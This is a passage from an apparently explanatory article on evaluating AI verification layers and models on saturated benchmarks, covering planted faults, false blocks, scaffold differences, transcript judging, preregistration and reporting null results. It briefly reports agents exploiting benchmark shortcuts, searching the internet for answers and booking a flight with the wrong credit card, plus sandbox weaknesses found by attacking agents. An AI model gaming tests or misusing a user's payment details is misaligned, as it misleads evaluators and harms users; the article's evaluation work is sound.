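With a model that fails 2% of the time, the shop would have needed about 10,000 requests to see 200 natural errors. The test also shows whether a layer is redundant or broken, which the score on a saturated benchmark cannot show.

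Planted faults do not measure how often the model makes mistakes or how often it can repair them. Suppose the model fails 2% of the time and repairs 60% of the errors that the layer catches. The repairs add 1.0 point to the pass rate. If each false block ruins a decision, a false-block rate of 2% subtracts 2.0 points, so the layer lowers the pass rate overall. Across the interval for the false-block rate, the net effect ranges from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.9. A team with a strong model should therefore test many more correct decisions than faulty ones, because the uncertainty about false blocks matters most.

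#### Testing with correct work as well

Mahmud's experiment shows that a test containing only planted faults can hide how often a model rejects correct work. He gave each of the 12 models a hardware module and its specification, and asked whether the module was correct. Half of the 228 modules had bugs. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy modules, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Together, the models missed 59 bugs and made 325 false rejections.

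A reviewer may also reject faulty work for the wrong reason, which gives the model that wrote it misleading feedback. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but named the real defect in only 41% of them. The faults also need checking. Mahmud found that 6 of his original 120 "buggy" modules had sound logic and failed only because of quirks in the simulation, and these six had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

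#### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a planted bug and a natural one, which a language model had written while trying to get the design right. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests. An estimate from planted bugs alone would have put the miss rate at about a third of its real value.

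Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural one is in code that a model generated to look right. He calculated his p-value of less than 0.001 as if the 504 verdicts were independent, but they concern only 42 designs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Still, natural bugs were harder for ten of the 12 models. They came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model family, and bugs from a current strong model could be even harder.

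Artificial errors also tend to be tidier than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that generated errors were mostly clean mistakes with a single cause, such as a wrong condition. Real students' errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the main categories. Annotators still mistook 84% of the generated programs for human work. Individual errors can therefore look realistic even when the set as a whole doesn't resemble the errors that occur in practice.

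Planted errors can be hard to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best reviewer caught 27%. A catch rate depends on which errors are planted as much as on the layer being tested. Researchers can make the planted errors more realistic by using ones that the same model made elsewhere, for instance on harder tasks or in real use.

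A perfect catch rate covers only the faults somebody thought of. Nguyen's evaluation software runs code written by agents inside a sealed container. Every version of the container withstood all of its own scripted attacks, but the AI agents that built and attacked the software still found nine serious weaknesses in the first three versions, all in what the container shared with the host computer.

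#### When catching planted faults brings no benefit

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested whether stricter checking improves automated research. The stricter checks filtered out more planted bad candidates but brought no measurable improvement on proposals the language models produced themselves. The paper explains that one of the checks had almost nothing to reject, which can also happen on a saturated benchmark.

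*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a test of whether a component inside a language model represents a particular concept. The test rejected all 16 fake components, but a separate experiment confirmed only 45% of the real components it accepted. The true share could be higher, because that experiment may have missed some genuine cases. Rejecting every planted fake is good evidence that a check isn't broken, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted results are correct.

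### Other outcomes on the same tasks

Two systems that pass the same tasks may differ in cost, speed or consistency. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers retire benchmarks too early because they look only at accuracy. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce a result from a published study using the study's code and data.

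The researchers began by reading the records of what agents had done. Of the benchmark's 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones to create CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

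The benchmark was still saturated after the repair. The best of 20 combinations of model, settings and scaffold passed all 39 tasks, and several others failed only one, scoring 97.4%. Costs differed much more than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same 97.4% as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort but cost about 60% less, which is useful for a company choosing between them.

In five further runs with each of five models, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. The runs also showed that the agents, which passed 93% of the time, gave an average confidence of only 32%, and that their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy scores had hidden this weakness. A verification layer that sent low-confidence answers to a person would therefore waste much of that person's time on this work.

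The largest differences came from the scaffold:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

With GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, Codex CLI beats CORE-Agent by 44 points, or 17 tasks. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent has the best score in the study. So a benchmark that is saturated for the best combinations of model and scaffold can still show that a scaffold suits a model badly. Smaller gaps in the table are uncertain, because each score comes from 39 tasks and the reasoning settings vary between some cells.

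Nadgir and colleagues also found that two scaffolds with identical scores for Opus 4.5 disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would have given 100%. They conclude that the scaffolds have complementary strengths, but this part of the study doesn't compare them with reruns of a single scaffold. Picking the best of three results for each task would raise the score even if all three came from the same scaffold.

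Finally, they measured whether an agent helps people. Five of the authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, working alone in half of the 50 sessions and with an agent in the other half. Working alone took 2.1 times as long. The estimate may be too low, because five of the solo sessions hit the three-hour limit. It may also be too high, because the participants knew which condition they were in and had an interest in the result.

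Records of agents' work can also reveal harm that a score leaves out. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) inspected such records in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found agents that searched the internet for a benchmark's answers or booked a flight with the wrong credit card.

The main danger of measuring more outcomes is that one of them will differ by chance. A researcher who compares two identical systems on ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The researcher therefore needs to name the main outcome in advance. If the original claim was about accuracy, a difference in cost doesn't support it.

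### Transcripts of solved tasks

A transcript is the full record of how a model worked on a task, including its reasoning and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examines whether transcripts can distinguish between models that all get the right answer.

The study recreated saturation from past results. It grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all solved it. The study used the remaining, harder tasks to measure each newer model's true ability. The prediction methods saw only transcripts of saturated tasks that the newer model had solved, so the model's score on those tasks carried no information.

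The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and judges which one came from the more capable model. Many such comparisons with older models of known ability place the new model on the ability scale. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores, so the typical error fell from about 1.17 to 0.51 units on the ability scale.

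The baseline was easy to beat. Because all the scores were perfect, it predicted that each new model would be as able as the average older one. Anyone who expected new models to be better would probably have predicted more accurately. The comparison shows that transcripts contain information about ability that the scores don't, but it doesn't show how much transcripts add to a sensible forecast.

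The method worked best for programming and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, its advantage was not statistically significant. The study included ten tests in those two fields, covering models from early 2024 to early 2026, and the method did no better than the baseline in four of them.

It failed worst on the first reasoning models in the early-2025 group, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics the squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judges underestimated all five, by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and hiding the reasoning text lowered the error only to 3.37. The judges had learned what ability looked like in older models, and the new ones worked differently. For safety, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because developers would not see how much abilities had jumped.

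Transcripts can therefore give a reason to doubt a tie. If judges consistently prefer the work of one of two tied models, harder tasks may well show a difference between them. Judging transcripts is less suited to measuring a verification layer, because judges can see the layer's rejections and might reward or punish them regardless of their effect on the result.

### Replacing a benchmark or reusing it

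The case for reuse is strongest when the question is about something other than accuracy. CORE-Bench v1.1 still separates agents by cost and detects a badly matched scaffold. Reuse also saves developers the cost of building and checking new tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives this cost as a reason why new benchmarks struggle to keep up with models. A new benchmark may also contain many faults that nobody has found, while people have had time to find faults in an old one.

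Nadgir and colleagues repaired and reused the tasks, and built a second set of 19 from other fields, such as physics and engineering. The top agents' accuracy scores were statistically indistinguishable on both sets. To find out which of two strong models is more accurate, or whether a layer makes a model more accurate, researchers need harder tasks, preferably many of them.

Replacing a benchmark breaks the link with earlier results. If a model scored 97% on the old test and its successor scores 60% on the new one, the two figures can't show whether the newer model is better. Repairing tasks causes a milder version of the same problem, as the changes in Terminal-Bench's pass rates show, so both conditions in a comparison have to use the same version of the tasks. One way to restore the link is to run several models on both the old and new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)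 uses results from many benchmarks to place models and tests on a single scale. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed its estimates very little, which suggests that such a link doesn't have to depend on any one test.

A harder benchmark may still be a poor test of a verification layer. If its tasks are hard because they need advanced mathematics, a layer that checks refund amounts will have no more refund errors to catch than before. A shop testing this layer would learn more from ordinary requests in which customers ask for larger refunds than they are owed, along with planted errors to confirm that the layer still catches them.

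## How to write up the result

Readers can interpret a null result near the ceiling only if the write-up shows what the test could have detected. Most papers that introduce benchmarks leave this out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 16% of them used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

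The articles came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the review doesn't cover later work or benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also omits papers that use an existing benchmark to compare scaffolds or verification layers. When second reviewers read 46 of the articles, their answers agreed only moderately with the first reviewers', so the exact percentage is uncertain. The share of articles with the statistics needed to support a null result may be lower than 16%, because an article counted even if it gave an interval for each score but none for the difference.

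### Before the run

1. State the question, including the model, the scaffold and the direction that matters. "Does this check improve the model?" and "Can the company remove this check?" need different tests.
2. Set the equivalence margin from the cost of an error.
3. Decide how many tasks the baseline must fail for a test of benefit to make sense, and what will happen if it fails fewer.
4. Register the plan publicly.
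5. Run the baseline once as a pilot and count the failures.

A check that breaks no passing tasks must fix at least six failing ones to reach significance with the exact McNemar test. If it has a one-half probability of fixing each of the baseline's failures, it has an 85% chance of fixing six or more when there are 15 failures, and a 79% chance when there are 14. For the third step, a researcher who wants 80% power to detect such a check could therefore require at least 15 baseline failures, or a pass rate of at most 149 out of 164 (91%).

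Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a similar rule as an example. If accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%, the researchers switch to harder items from a backup set. They have to write the rule down before they see the results.

The pilot has to be large enough to measure headroom. İşcan's pilot had seven problems, and a model that passes 80% of such problems will pass all seven 21% of the time. Running the baseline on the full benchmark avoids this. The main comparison should then use new runs, so that regression to the mean doesn't bias the comparison.

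Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. It matters more when experiments are cheap to run. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring (the tendency of estimates to drift towards a recently seen number), varying choices including the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion. Vaccaro studied behavioural experiments, but comparisons of verification layers carry a similar risk because researchers also choose the prompts, retry limits and models.

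In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of whether models propose candidates that have already failed, the log for one experiment puts the registration at 06:49:05, 38 seconds before the first paid model call. These timestamps show that registration came first, but timestamps can't show how many versions a team tried beforehand. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilots, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. *Visible but Not Avoided* also uses a careful label for tests registered after the team had seen earlier results on the same data: "preregistered follow-up tests, not independent confirmations".

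*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard, in which researchers register their prompts and analysis, then run the confirmatory test on a model released later. This makes it hard to tune the experiment in advance, because a prompt tuned to give the desired result on one model often fails to do so on another. On a nearly saturated benchmark, however, the next model will probably score even closer to the ceiling, so such a plan especially needs a ceiling rule.

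A plan may also need repairs when software breaks. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, documented the repairs in three of their own studies. None changed a criterion for judging the results, a threshold or the scoring rule. Two changed the design before any data existed, and the researchers recorded the reason each time. The same limit seems sensible for a ceiling rule. A team may fix a crashing scorer, but it should not change the requirement of 15 failures.

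### After the run

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Passes and failures in each condition, and any excluded tasks | Percentages hide how few failures there were |
| How many tasks both conditions, only one, or neither passed | Readers can repeat the test and combine it with other studies |
| An interval for the difference | It gives the range of effects that remain plausible |
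| The minimum detectable difference | A null result means little if the study would have missed a difference that matters |
| The attainable maximum | It caps the gain, and faulty tasks may put it below 100% |
| The firing rate and the number of false blocks | A layer that did nothing and a layer whose repairs and damage cancel out can have the same score |
| The result of the sensitivity control | It is evidence that the test can register a difference |
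| Exact versions and settings of the model, scaffold and layer | A change in any of them can change the score |
| The dates of the runs | A provider may update a model without renaming it |

Small technical details can change a result. İşcan ran the tiny Qwen model through a web interface because the command-line version silently cut prompts off at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The full Popperian instructions were about 4,874 tokens long. With the command-line version, the experiment would have compared the plain prompt with a truncated one, and readers could not have detected this from the scores. For such reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluations that lock the versions they test in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

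Researchers should also disclose whether they looked at the results before the study ended. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting an AI assistant's stored notes more explicitly makes different models interpret them the same way. They checked the averages at five points during the study, and at the smaller sample sizes the rewriting seemed to improve agreement on facts. With all 172 notes, agreement rose only from 0.730 to 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.014 to +0.033.

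They also report that the study had 80% power to detect a change of about 0.033, nearly four times the change they observed. So they don't conclude that rewriting has no effect. It may have an effect too small for this study to detect, or the models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the wording. They state that they had not preregistered the analysis.

### A sample results paragraph

A complete paragraph on the 164-task comparison of a model with and without a check could read as follows. The test results come from the earlier calculations, and the other details are invented.

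> The registered plan of 16 November 2026 set the margin for harm at 2 percentage points. It allowed a test of benefit only if the model failed at least 15 of the 164 tasks in a pilot without the check. The model failed 5, so this comparison tests only for harm, and a reserve set of 400 harder tasks tests for benefit (next section). Both conditions started from the same new first attempts, one per task. The model passed 160 tasks without the check (97.6%) and 162 with it (98.8%), a difference of +1.2 points (95% paired score interval −1.7 to +4.7). It passed 159 tasks in both conditions and failed 1 in both. The check fixed 3 tasks and broke 1 (exact McNemar p = 0.625). The largest possible gain was 2.4 points, but even with a check that breaks nothing, 80% power requires a true gain of about 4.8 points. The data rule out a loss of 2 points or more (one-sided p = 0.019) but do not show whether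 the check helps. The check fired on 8 tasks (4.9%). Five of these were false blocks, one of which ruined a correct solution. In separate controls, the check caught 85 of 100 planted faults (95% interval 77% to 91%) and raised a smaller model's score from 98 to 121 of the 164 tasks. We ran everything on 1 and 2 December 2026 with model-a-2026-10-20 at default settings, scaffold 3.2 and check 1.4.

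The interval extends to +4.7 points, although the largest possible gain on these tasks was 2.4, because it covers possible results on new tasks of the same kind, where the model might fail more often.

The paragraph also contains a positive finding. A ceiling limits how much a check can improve the score, but it doesn't hide damage, because the check could have broken any of the 160 correct solutions. A saturated benchmark can therefore be quite a good test of whether a check lowers the pass rate.

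### Three faulty versions

A hurried author might sum up the same numbers in one of three short sentences. The second is for a case where the scores of 160 and 162 came from two different models.

| Faulty sentence | What is wrong with it | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The layer does not help." | Even a perfect layer would have reached significance in only about one study in five. | "This test could not show whether the layer helps." |
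| "The models are equivalent." | The data don't support equivalence within 2 points (p = 0.28). They do support it within 5, but the second model had only 2.4 points to gain. | "The two models' pass rates on these tasks differ by less than 5 points, which the ceiling largely guarantees." |
| "The system is safe." | Two failures in 164 tasks are compatible with a failure rate of 3.8%, and the tasks did not test for harmful actions. | "The system failed 2 of 164 programming tasks. This test did not measure safety." |

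The second mistake is easy to make even in a careful paper. İşcan calls all four Sonnet prompts "statistically equivalent" within 5 points because the intervals for all six pairs lie inside that margin. But the plain prompt scored less than 5 points below the maximum, so no other prompt could have beaten it by that much. The comparison is informative only about whether the full instructions lowered the score. They could have lowered it by much more than 5 points, and the interval makes that implausible.

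### What each result permits

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of result supports, starting with problems that make it impossible to test for a benefit. In the table, *m* is the margin set in advance.

| What the researchers observed | Verdict | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline failed fewer tasks than the plan required, or the sensitivity control showed no difference | Untestable here | "This test could not show whether the check helps." |
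| Enough headroom and a working control, but the interval includes both zero and differences larger than *m* | Inconclusive | "The data are compatible with no difference and with one large enough to matter." |
| Headroom well above *m*, a working control, and a 90% interval that lies inside ±*m* | Equivalent on these tasks | "On these tasks, with this model and scaffold, the difference is smaller than *m*." |
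| The 95% interval excludes zero | Difference found | "On these tasks, the check changed the pass rate by this many points", followed by the interval |

If the baseline is at the ceiling but the control worked, researchers can add a sentence about harm, as in the sample paragraph. The last two verdicts can both be true when the difference is real but too small to matter. Every sentence is limited to the tasks tested, and a claim about other work needs evidence that those tasks resemble that work.

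İşcan's study contains three of the four cases. A 5-point gain on Sonnet was untestable. On Qwen, the tie between the full instructions and the bare headings was inconclusive with a 5-point margin. The full instructions' lead over the plain prompt on Qwen was a clear difference (95% interval 14.0 to 29.9 points). The average effect of the reviewer Gringras tested is an example of the fourth case, equivalence.

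İşcan also separates two kinds of failed prediction, and other authors could do the same. A hypothesis is "not supported" if the interval excludes the predicted effect, and "not met" if the estimate falls short but the interval still includes the predicted effect. On Qwen, the prediction that the full instructions would beat the placebo by 5 points was "not met", because the observed gain was 2.4 points and the interval ran up to 9.2.

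### Results that nobody publishes

Suppose many teams test a check that breaks nothing and halves the true failure rate from 4 to 2 in 164, a gain of 1.2 points. About 1.6% of the teams will see the six fixes they need for significance, a gain of 3.7 points. If only those teams publish, every published gain will be at least three times the true one. If the check is useless, the few significant results will be false, and readers will not see the null results that would have made them suspicious.

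Psychologists have seen how far such selection can distort a field. In a large 2015 replication project cited by Vaccaro, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The replicated effects were about half as large as the originals. Selective publication, small samples and flexible analysis all contributed.

Machine learning researchers have a similar incentive, because reviewers tend to reward new methods for beating the best existing score. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this also wastes money and computing time, since teams repeat experiments that have already failed for others.

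Registered reports address the problem when journals select papers. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the experiment is run. If they approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle. According to Cambridge University Press' *FAQs for registered reports*, reviewers in the second round consider how well the authors carried out the study, not what they found. Ordinary preregistration doesn't include acceptance in principle. Early review also helps with saturated benchmarks, because a reviewer can ask how many tasks the baseline fails while the authors can still choose harder ones.

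In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for registered reports in natural language processing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that these were really registered reports, which are harder to organise because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for each plan. In 2024, Karl and colleagues wrote that preregistration had still not caught on in machine learning. In software engineering, ICSME, a conference on software maintenance, continued its registered-reports track for 2026 in partnership with a journal (*Call for Registrations*).

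The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP scheduled its seventh edition for October 2026. It welcomes studies showing that part of a published system contributes less than reported, and that part could be a verification layer. In 2026 it also invited authors to name the work that reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it.

For its December 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) added "Negative Results" as a category for papers in its main programme. It also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes failed reproductions as well as successful ones, if a partner journal has already accepted the paper.

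The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require a negative result in the new category to be surprising, to change how researchers think about an important question, and to include deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't work out. A tie on a saturated benchmark would usually fail all three requirements. A paper might meet them if it showed, with planted faults and harder tasks, that a widely used verification layer doesn't help strong models.

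### Are ceiling-limited nulls worth publishing?

The NeurIPS guidelines suggest an objection to publishing null results from saturated benchmarks at all. If a test could not have shown a benefit, readers learn nothing about the benefit from the test's failure to show one, and reviewers could better spend their time elsewhere. This seems like a sound argument against full conference papers on a single tied result.

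An inconclusive result is still worth publishing, because several uninformative studies can be informative together. Suppose ten teams each test the same check on a different set of 164 tasks, and each finds three fixes and one break. Each team has p = 0.625. Together they have 30 fixes and 10 breaks, and the exact test gives p = 0.002. This calculation requires every team to publish its discordant pairs, including any team that found more breaks than fixes. A short note or an appendix to a paper on another topic is enough, as long as it gives the counts and versions.

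The false blocks are also worth publishing. A strong model produces many correct solutions on a saturated benchmark, which makes it easy to measure how often a layer rejects them. Other teams can use that rate to decide whether to install the layer.

### Can the ceiling excuse any failure?

The more serious objection is that someone who believes in a useless check can explain every null result by saying the tasks were too easy, so no evidence would ever count against the check.

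A rule fixed in advance prevents this. In the sample paragraph, the rule depends only on how many tasks the model fails without the check, so the researchers have to apply it before they know how the check performs. Whether they like the result therefore can't affect whether they invoke the ceiling. The rule also specifies the reserve set on which the check must be shown to work.

The plan must then state what result on the reserve set would count against the check. For example, the researchers could agree to stop claiming a worthwhile benefit if the data rule out a gain of 5 points. If the check has no effect and the two conditions disagree on 10% of the tasks, about 250 tasks give an 80% chance of ruling out such a gain, so a reserve set of 400 is large enough. If the baseline is at the ceiling on the reserve set too, the researchers report that they have no evidence of a benefit. They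 may propose a third test, but they may not recommend the check in the meantime on the grounds that nobody has refuted it.

İşcan registered eight hypotheses with thresholds, but none of the thresholds concerned the plain prompt's baseline score. A sceptic could therefore object that the ceiling was offered as an explanation only after the study failed to find a 5-point gain. That objection fails here because a gain of only 4.9 points was possible. If the plain prompt had scored 90%, a 5-point gain would have been possible but hard to detect, and readers could not have told whether the ceiling was a fair explanation or an excuse.
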